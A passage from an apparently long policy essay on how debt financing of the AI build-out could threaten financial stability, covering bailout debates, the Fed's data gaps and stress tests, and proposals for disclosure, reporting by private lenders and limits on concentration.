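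Kevin Frazier, a law professor, made a broader version of the argument in The Fulcrum's *Is AI too big to fail?* He feared that businesses and public services could come to rely on AI so heavily that taxpayers would have to rescue the companies that make it. He recommended keeping public services able to work without AI, avoiding dependence on any one model and encouraging more competition.

An AI developer that goes bankrupt may still have a business that someone wants to buy. Anthropic, for example, already charges its customers far more than it spends on the computing to serve them. If the same were true of a bankrupt developer, a new owner could stop developing new models and run the existing service at a profit, at least until competitors' better models drew customers away. The failure of a cloud company would be more dangerous, because many developers and their customers may depend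 on its data centers.

Jobs were the main argument for rescuing the automakers in 2008. GM, Chrysler, their dealers and their suppliers supported more than a million jobs, many in towns with few other employers. AI developers employ only thousands of people each, and a finished data center needs a small staff. The job losses in an AI bust would mostly be in construction and equipment. Rescuing one developer would do little for those workers unless the government also paid for more data centers when there were already too many.

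### The arguments against, and whether a refusal would last

Moral hazard is the usual objection to a rescue. Lenders have yet to finance much of the planned build-out, so a belief in rescues would affect many future decisions. A rescue would also reward the companies that borrowed most. A cautious rival that had kept enough cash to survive might have bought the failed company's data centers cheaply, but would instead have to compete with a company backed by government money.

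This makes it sensible to promise now that there will be no bailout, but the promise would be hard to keep. Suppose a rescue would cost $50 billion and letting the companies fail would cost the economy $200 billion. Once the crisis has arrived, refusing to help cannot undo the reckless loans, so officials will be tempted to pay the $50 billion whatever they said earlier. Lenders can work this out in advance, so they may not believe the promise.

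In September 2008 the House voted down the $700 billion rescue, share prices plunged the same day, and the House passed an amended version four days later. A resolution against a rescue can still help by making it embarrassing for politicians to change their minds. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing a bailout. If enough politicians believe that, the political risk of a rescue could outweigh the economic case for it.

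A complete ban would be risky too. Casar's resolution opposes special assistance to "financial firms with exposure to the artificial intelligence sector", and almost every large bank has some exposure. The qualification that the firms must be insolvent matters a lot because solvency is so hard to judge in a panic. As Fed chair, Jerome Powell opposed further limits on section 13(3) because the Fed needs to be able to respond "flexibly and nimbly". The easiest way to make a no-bailout promise believable is probably to reduce the damage a failure would do, so that officials would have less reason to break the promise.

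### Do lenders already count on a rescue?

Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, wrote that companies and investors "may be" gambling that the government will bail them out as in 2008. This is hard to establish because lenders don't announce that they expect a bailout, though the expectation would affect the interest rates they accept.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big American mortgage companies, are the classic case. Their bonds stated that the government did not guarantee them, but investors assumed it would pay anyway, and the two companies borrowed at rates perhaps 0.4 percentage points lower than similar private firms did. In September 2008 the government took control of both, and investors who held their ordinary bonds got all their money back.

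To look for the same thing in AI debt, start with what a lender ought to charge. Let *p* be the yearly chance of default, *L* the share of the loan that a default would destroy, and *g* the chance that the government would cover the loss. The extra interest *s* that makes up for expected losses is then about

*s* = *p* × *L* × (1 − *g*)

which we can turn around to estimate the chance of rescue that lenders have in mind:

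*g* = 1 − *s* / (*p* × *L*)

Suppose an AI company pays 1.5 percentage points more interest than the Treasury, and lenders would lose half their money if it defaulted. The answer depends almost entirely on how risky we think the company is.

| Yearly chance of default | Expected loss without a rescue | Implied chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% | None |
| 4% | 2% | 25% |
| 6% | 3% | 50% |

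No one knows a young AI company's default risk to within a percentage point, so a low interest rate could equally mean that lenders expect a rescue or that they are optimistic about AI. (Lenders also usually want some reward for bearing risk, which would make the implied chance of rescue somewhat higher.) Researchers studying banks could use credit ratings, because the agencies published one rating that assumed government help and another that didn't. There is no long record of such paired ratings for technology companies.

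Another method is to examine how borrowing costs responded to news. If lenders were expecting a government rescue, AI companies' borrowing costs should have risen relative to those of other companies with the same ratings when Sacks ruled out a bailout. But Friar's remark had also made people wonder whether OpenAI needed help, which would raise borrowing costs too. In addition, OpenAI had no widely traded bonds to track.

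Comparing share and bond prices may be more informative. The rescues of Continental Illinois and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac protected creditors, while shareholders lost almost everything. Lenders who expect the same protection should worry less when a company's shares collapse. If an AI borrower's shares fell by half and its bonds hardly moved, while the bonds of similar companies dropped after similar share declines, that would be some reason to suspect that lenders were counting on a government rescue.

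The contracts mostly suggest that lenders are not certain of a rescue. Lenders who were sure the government would save OpenAI would have had little need for Nvidia's guarantee on the Ohio campus, and Hyperion's lenders charge extra interest despite Meta's promises. The rising price of insurance on Nvidia's own debt is also hard to reconcile with complete confidence in a rescue.

These clues concern the rescue of particular companies, but lenders could reasonably expect the Fed to support the whole bond market in a crisis, as it did in 2020. That expectation would lower borrowing costs for every company with a good credit rating, in AI or not, so comparing AI companies with others would not reveal it. It would also help the AI build-out most, because no other industry is now selling so many new bonds.

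## What closer scrutiny by the Fed would involve

Schmid's first job was as a bank examiner, and examiners usually study one bank at a time. Discussing AI finance "on a macro level" means also looking at how banks, funds and companies depend on one another. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (May 2026) lists these as separate duties in its opening pages. The Fed promotes the soundness of individual institutions and also seeks to "minimize and contain systemic risks".

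An emergency plan that works for one lender can fail if every lender follows it. Suppose ten lenders each own $1 billion of the same AI bonds, and buyers normally take $500 million of them a day. Each lender plans to sell its bonds in an emergency, which would take two days if it sold alone. An examiner reviewing each plan separately would find nothing wrong. But if all ten lenders sold at once, the sales would take 20 days at falling prices, and some lenders might need the cash sooner.

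The Federal Reserve's *Overview* (2026) sorts weaknesses into four groups: high asset prices, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage at financial firms, and funding that investors might suddenly withdraw. AI finance belongs in all four, so a specialist in share prices and one in private credit could each report a moderate problem without noticing that the same few companies are behind both.

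### What the Fed can and cannot see

Every American bank files detailed accounts each quarter, and large bank holding companies file a separate set. The charts in the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* draw on both. The Fed also collects details of each business loan of $1 million or more from the largest banks, so it can look up how much they have lent to a particular cloud company. Anyone can read the terms of public bonds and the filings of listed companies, but the rest of the financing is harder to trace.

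| Part of the chain | What the Fed can see | What it cannot see well |
|---|---|---|
| Bank loans | Borrower, amount and terms at the largest banks | What a private credit fund did with the money it borrowed |
| Public bonds | Amount, interest rate and repayment date | Many of the current owners, especially abroad |
| Private credit | Rough size and borrowing of the larger funds | Loan terms, and what the loans would sell for |
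| Project companies | Their bank loans and public debt | How much of the riskier debt each investor holds |
| Guarantees | Totals in the guarantor's filings | Which lenders are relying on the same guarantor |

Some of the missing information is scattered across existing reports. Business development companies publish lists of their loans, and life insurers report their investments to state regulators. But a loan to Beignet, the company that owns the Hyperion campus, is listed under a name that doesn't mention Meta. Adding up all the lending that depends on Meta requires knowing which project companies Meta rents from.

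Estimates of AI-related debt also vary. EconoTimes cited an estimate of $599 billion issued in 2026, compared with the Fed's count of more than $680 billion, and attributed the gap to different definitions. Some of the borrowing is in structured credit (securities made by packaging loans together), according to 樊's summary of the Fed's November report. Structured credit is harder to count than ordinary bonds.

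Even a complete list of lenders would not show how much of a tenant's revenue came from outside circular financing deals. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned in November that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

### Gomes's complaint and the November report

Three weeks after Schmid's speech, Joao Gomes, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and a visiting scholar at the Philadelphia Fed, addressed the missing data in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (2026). He argued that the Fed had spent the years since 2008 learning about banks, housing and mortgages, while the next weakness would probably be somewhere else. He wanted it to study private lenders just as closely and find out where the leverage was, which lenders had funded long projects with short-term money, and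 who would ultimately bear a loss. He also called for models of how losses would spread if revenue fell short or chips became obsolete early.

Gomes drew this lesson from the mortgage crisis. He thought the Fed's main failure before 2008 was that it did not understand a quickly changing mortgage system, rather than that it set the wrong interest rate. He did not think AI was another subprime market, and he said predicting another crisis was unwarranted.

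In his essay, Gomes also argued against raising interest rates in response to AI, whereas Schmid wanted tighter policy. Gomes feared that higher rates could push weak borrowers into default before anyone knew who had lent to them, and stop investment that would have made the country more productive. His main example was the 1990s, when Fed chair Alan Greenspan largely resisted pressure to raise rates. Unemployment kept falling and inflation stayed low.

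The example supports his argument less than it seems to. Inflation was mostly below 2 percent in the late 1990s, compared with 3.6 percent in the autumn of 2026. Greenspan's Fed eventually raised its main rate from 4.75 to 6.5 percent in 1999 and 2000, and the dot-com crash followed. But the case for better data holds whoever is right about rates. If the Fed has to raise them to control inflation, it has even more reason to find out which lenders are vulnerable.

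The November report addressed part of Gomes's complaint by giving totals for public debt, off-balance-sheet commitments and bank exposure. According to Lichtenberg, the closest the report had come a year earlier was a discussion of AI in algorithmic trading. But the November report still left gaps on private credit and on who ultimately holds the riskier debt, so Gomes's title remained largely right about the lenders, though it was out of date about the borrowers.

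### Barr on what happens when nobody knows who is exposed

Michael Barr, the Fed's former head of bank supervision, spoke about the report in Milan on 16 November. The speech, *Some Potential Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2026), was his fourth within a year entirely about AI. Lichtenberg reported Barr's warning that complicated financing can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides".

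To see why, suppose there are ten funds, each with assets that should be worth $100 a share. One of them holds bad AI loans and is worth only $60 a share. If investors know which one, they leave that fund and the other nine carry on. If they don't know, a share in any of the ten is worth $96 on average. An investor who can still withdraw $100 has good reason to do so, whichever fund she is in. All ten may then have to sell assets, including the nine that hold no bad loans.

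Barr also warned, EconoTimes reported, that hedge funds' high borrowing could force them to sell quickly after a sharp reversal. Suppose a fund has $10 billion of its own money and borrows $40 billion, so it owns $50 billion of shares, five times its own money. If the shares fall by 4 percent, a fairly ordinary drop, it has $48 billion of shares and only $8 billion of its own money. To get back to five times, it has to sell $8 billion of shares, a sixth of what it owns. Barr wanted banks to keep monitoring their exposure to trading partners with large AI positions.

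Large cloud companies and chipmakers also own more than $100 billion of shares in AI developers and cloud start-ups, Barr said. These investments are a small part of the investors' business, but the start-ups depend on them. A supplier could therefore stop funding a customer at little direct cost and leave the customer unable to pay its landlord. An examiner who looked only at the supplier's accounts would probably miss this risk.

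Barr was less concerned about direct losses. He said the debt behind the boom was still limited and the largest banks had strong capital. So his main worry was that lenders and funds would react badly to losses they couldn't locate, and better information could help prevent that reaction.

In June, Barr had warned that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could create a credit "sugar high" and encourage excessive risk-taking (Campbell, 2026, *Fed's Barr*). The Fed announced in October 2025 that it would cut its supervision and regulation staff by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Closer scrutiny of AI finance would have to compete with other work for the remaining staff's time.

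### Warsh's task force and the staff's scenarios

On the day Barr spoke in Milan, Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair since the spring, opened a conference in San Francisco on AI, productivity and jobs. He said the Board's staff had begun to work through possible futures for AI. *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes* (Pringle, 2026) compared this with the contingency planning that big banks do. Warsh called the results "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and said the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff had not drawn.

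In the best case he described, AI makes the economy more productive, workers and owners share the gains, and growth stays above its long-run average. In other cases, automation raises unemployment, or hostile users of AI attack critical infrastructure. The scenario closest to Schmid's question is that AI falls short of expectations. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) quoted him as saying that expected returns "could turn down and equity valuations could fall", causing a slowdown and higher unemployment.

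This account covers falling share prices and weaker spending but doesn't mention lenders. To answer Schmid, the staff would have to include debt in the analysis. They could assume, for example, that a large AI developer stops paying for computing, then estimate which cloud companies could still pay their rent, which guarantors would have to pay, and which lenders would run short of cash. These estimates would require the same data that Gomes found missing.

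The conference was the work of one of five task forces that Warsh announced in June, seven weeks before Schmid spoke. The Washington Examiner's *Warsh announces five task forces to overhaul Fed* (2026) lists their subjects as communications, the Fed's balance sheet, data sources, productivity and jobs, and the Fed's approach to inflation. None is about financial stability. The data group could take up Gomes's questions, but it will more likely concentrate on statistics about jobs and prices, because Warsh called all five areas "central to the broad conduct of monetary policy".

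The Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026) assigns the productivity group to study AI "in pursuit of our employment and inflation mandates". The group's leaders are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, Asha Sharma, an executive at Microsoft, and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. They know a lot about AI, which makes them a reasonable choice to study productivity, but all three work for firms that gain from investment in AI, so they would be a strange choice to investigate its debts.

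### What the stress test covers

The Fed runs a stress test every year to estimate each bank's losses and income over nine quarters in a hypothetical recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10 percent, share prices fell by half and commercial property lost 30 percent of its value. Banks with larger estimated losses generally have to hold more capital.

The Fed's stress test includes banks' AI lending, as EconoTimes noted, but the Fed projects losses from economy-wide conditions such as unemployment, interest rates and property prices. The published scenario doesn't include demand for computing or the resale price of chips.

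Two hypothetical banks each have $100 billion of loans. One has lent $5 billion of that to AI borrowers and the other $20 billion. Suppose that all loans lose 6 percent in a severe recession, and that in an AI bust with a milder recession, AI loans lose 40 percent and other loans lose 3 percent.

| | Loss in a severe recession | Loss in an AI bust |
|---|---|---|
| Bank with $5 billion of AI loans | $6 billion | $4.85 billion |
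| Bank with $20 billion of AI loans | $6 billion | $10.4 billion |

The ordinary test is harsher for the first bank, and probably for most banks. But it makes the two banks look equally safe, even though the second would lose more than twice as much in an AI bust.

The test also leaves out private lenders, life insurers and smaller banks. It assumes that the banks keep lending as before, so it doesn't measure the damage they could do to one another by selling assets or cutting off borrowers. In 2025, the Fed ran separate exploratory exercises in which private lenders got into trouble and five large hedge funds failed. The big banks came through well, but the exercises did not affect how much capital any bank had to hold.

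### What other authorities have asked for

The Bank of England has gone further in bringing private lenders into this kind of exercise. In its first, it gave about 50 banks, funds and insurers an imaginary market shock and asked what each would do. It then added up the answers, told the participants how markets would react, and asked again. The results, published in November 2024, showed that some funds were counting on loans their banks did not intend to make, which the Bank could not have learned by questioning only the funds or only the banks.

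In December 2025 the Bank of England started a second exercise, on private equity and private credit, asking large fund managers and banks how they would respond to a global downturn. AI lending has since made the subject more urgent. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that trouble in one area has become more likely to spread to others. It also says that the British financial system had coped well with the year's swings in expectations about AI.

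In July 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's large economies, recommended that its members monitor borrowing by funds and other nonbank lenders, fill the gaps in their data, and consider limits where positions are too concentrated. The recommendations aren't binding, but they would apply to AI lending as well as to other markets.

### Four ways to look harder

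**Disclosure of guarantees.** American companies already have to report the most they could owe under their guarantees, but the details can be spread over many pages. A standard table could show who benefits from each large guarantee, what would trigger it and when it ends. Lenders could then see how many others were relying on the same guarantor. This would help the kind of market discipline that the economist Tobias Adrian described in a paper for an ECB forum (2026). He argued that AI did not yet look like a classic bubble because investors were still distinguishing between companies, paying high prices for some chipmakers while selling parts of the software sector.

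Companies could fill in the table with little effort, since they have the contracts. The larger drawback is that they would reveal commercially sensitive information. If a chipmaker promises that its chips will keep 40 percent of their value for four years, publishing that promise would show rivals and customers something about how fast it expects the chips to age. Companies could report such details to regulators in confidence, but investors would then lose most of the benefit. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the body that sets accounting standards make the rules, so the Fed could only argue for the change.

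**Reporting by private lenders.** Funds and insurers could report each large AI loan to regulators, naming the borrower, the main tenant and any guarantor, and explaining how they funded the loan. If all lenders used the same code for a given company, the Fed could take just minutes to add up the reported loans that depended on OpenAI or Oracle. If 200 lenders each spent $1 million a year on these reports, the total annual cost would be $200 million, or 0.02 percent of a $1 trillion market.

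Private lenders may object that they don't take insured deposits and that their investors accepted the risk, but this objection is weaker for a fund that borrows from banks. The Fed has no general power to demand reports from these funds, though it can question the banks that lend to them. A bank that takes a fund's loans as collateral normally receives a list of them, and the Fed could ask the largest banks to report which of these loans are AI-related. This would miss funds that don't borrow from those banks, but it would cover many that could cause losses at a bank.

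The Fed could add an AI scenario to its stress test on its own authority, and it already has much of the loan data. The scenario could combine the usual recession with a fall in the price of computing, the failure of one major tenant and a weakened guarantor. This would mainly take staff time, at least if the results did not change how much capital banks had to hold. A bank with $20 billion of AI loans might still lend less after a bad result, which is partly the purpose of the test.

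Choosing the scenario would be difficult. Passing a test that is too mild would give false reassurance about the banks, while newspapers may report a severe scenario as a prediction. Warsh's warning that scenarios are not forecasts would help, as would publishing several scenarios.

**Limits on concentration.** A large bank generally may not have more than 25 percent of its core capital at risk with any one borrower. The rules already count some guarantees toward that limit and treat closely connected borrowers as one. Regulators could tighten the treatment of project companies that share a tenant, or set a threshold for a bank's total AI lending. They did something similar for commercial property in December 2006, when they told banks with heavy concentrations to expect closer supervision, but many banks already held the loans that would later cause them to fail.

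Limits on banks' AI lending have the most serious drawback of these proposals. If a bank reaches its limit, a private credit fund may make the next loan instead, perhaps with money from another bank. The risk would remain, but the Fed would find it harder to see. Limits therefore make more sense after the Fed has better information about private lenders. A crude limit would also treat a loan to Microsoft like a loan to a start-up with one customer.

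### Would scrutiny slow investment or suggest a rescue?

The industry usually objects that oversight slows useful investment. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that Andreessen warned at the San Francisco conference that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. This objection is stronger against limits on lending than against reporting requirements. Suppose new reporting rules raised the interest rate on an $8 billion data-center loan by a quarter of a percentage point. The owner would pay $20 million more a year, less than 1 percent of the $2.46 billion in revenue that the example site needed to break even. A project that couldn't afford this was probably too risky already. A limit that blocked the loan could cost far more, especially if customers were already waiting to use the data center.

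Another worry is that watching AI companies closely would make them look protected. Lenders might assume that the government studies only companies it intends to save, and so charge them less interest. The 2009 bank stress tests offer some precedent. In May of that year, the Fed published results for 19 large banks and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The results calmed investors, partly because the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it privately.

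Companies have usually disliked being singled out by the government without a promise of money. The insurer MetLife sued to escape its designation as systemically important and won in 2016. GE Capital sold most of its business and persuaded regulators to drop the label the same year. The two firms would have had more reason to keep the label if lenders had treated it as a valuable guarantee, but they may have decided that the strict rules attached to it outweighed any benefit.

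The riskiest approach would therefore be to draw up an official list of important AI companies without placing new obligations on them, because they would still benefit from any reassurance the list gave their lenders. Regulators can reduce this danger by studying lenders and contracts across the whole market instead. A dashboard like the one Mary Daly proposed could do this if it tracked how much lending depended on the same few tenants and how quickly lenders could lose their own funding.
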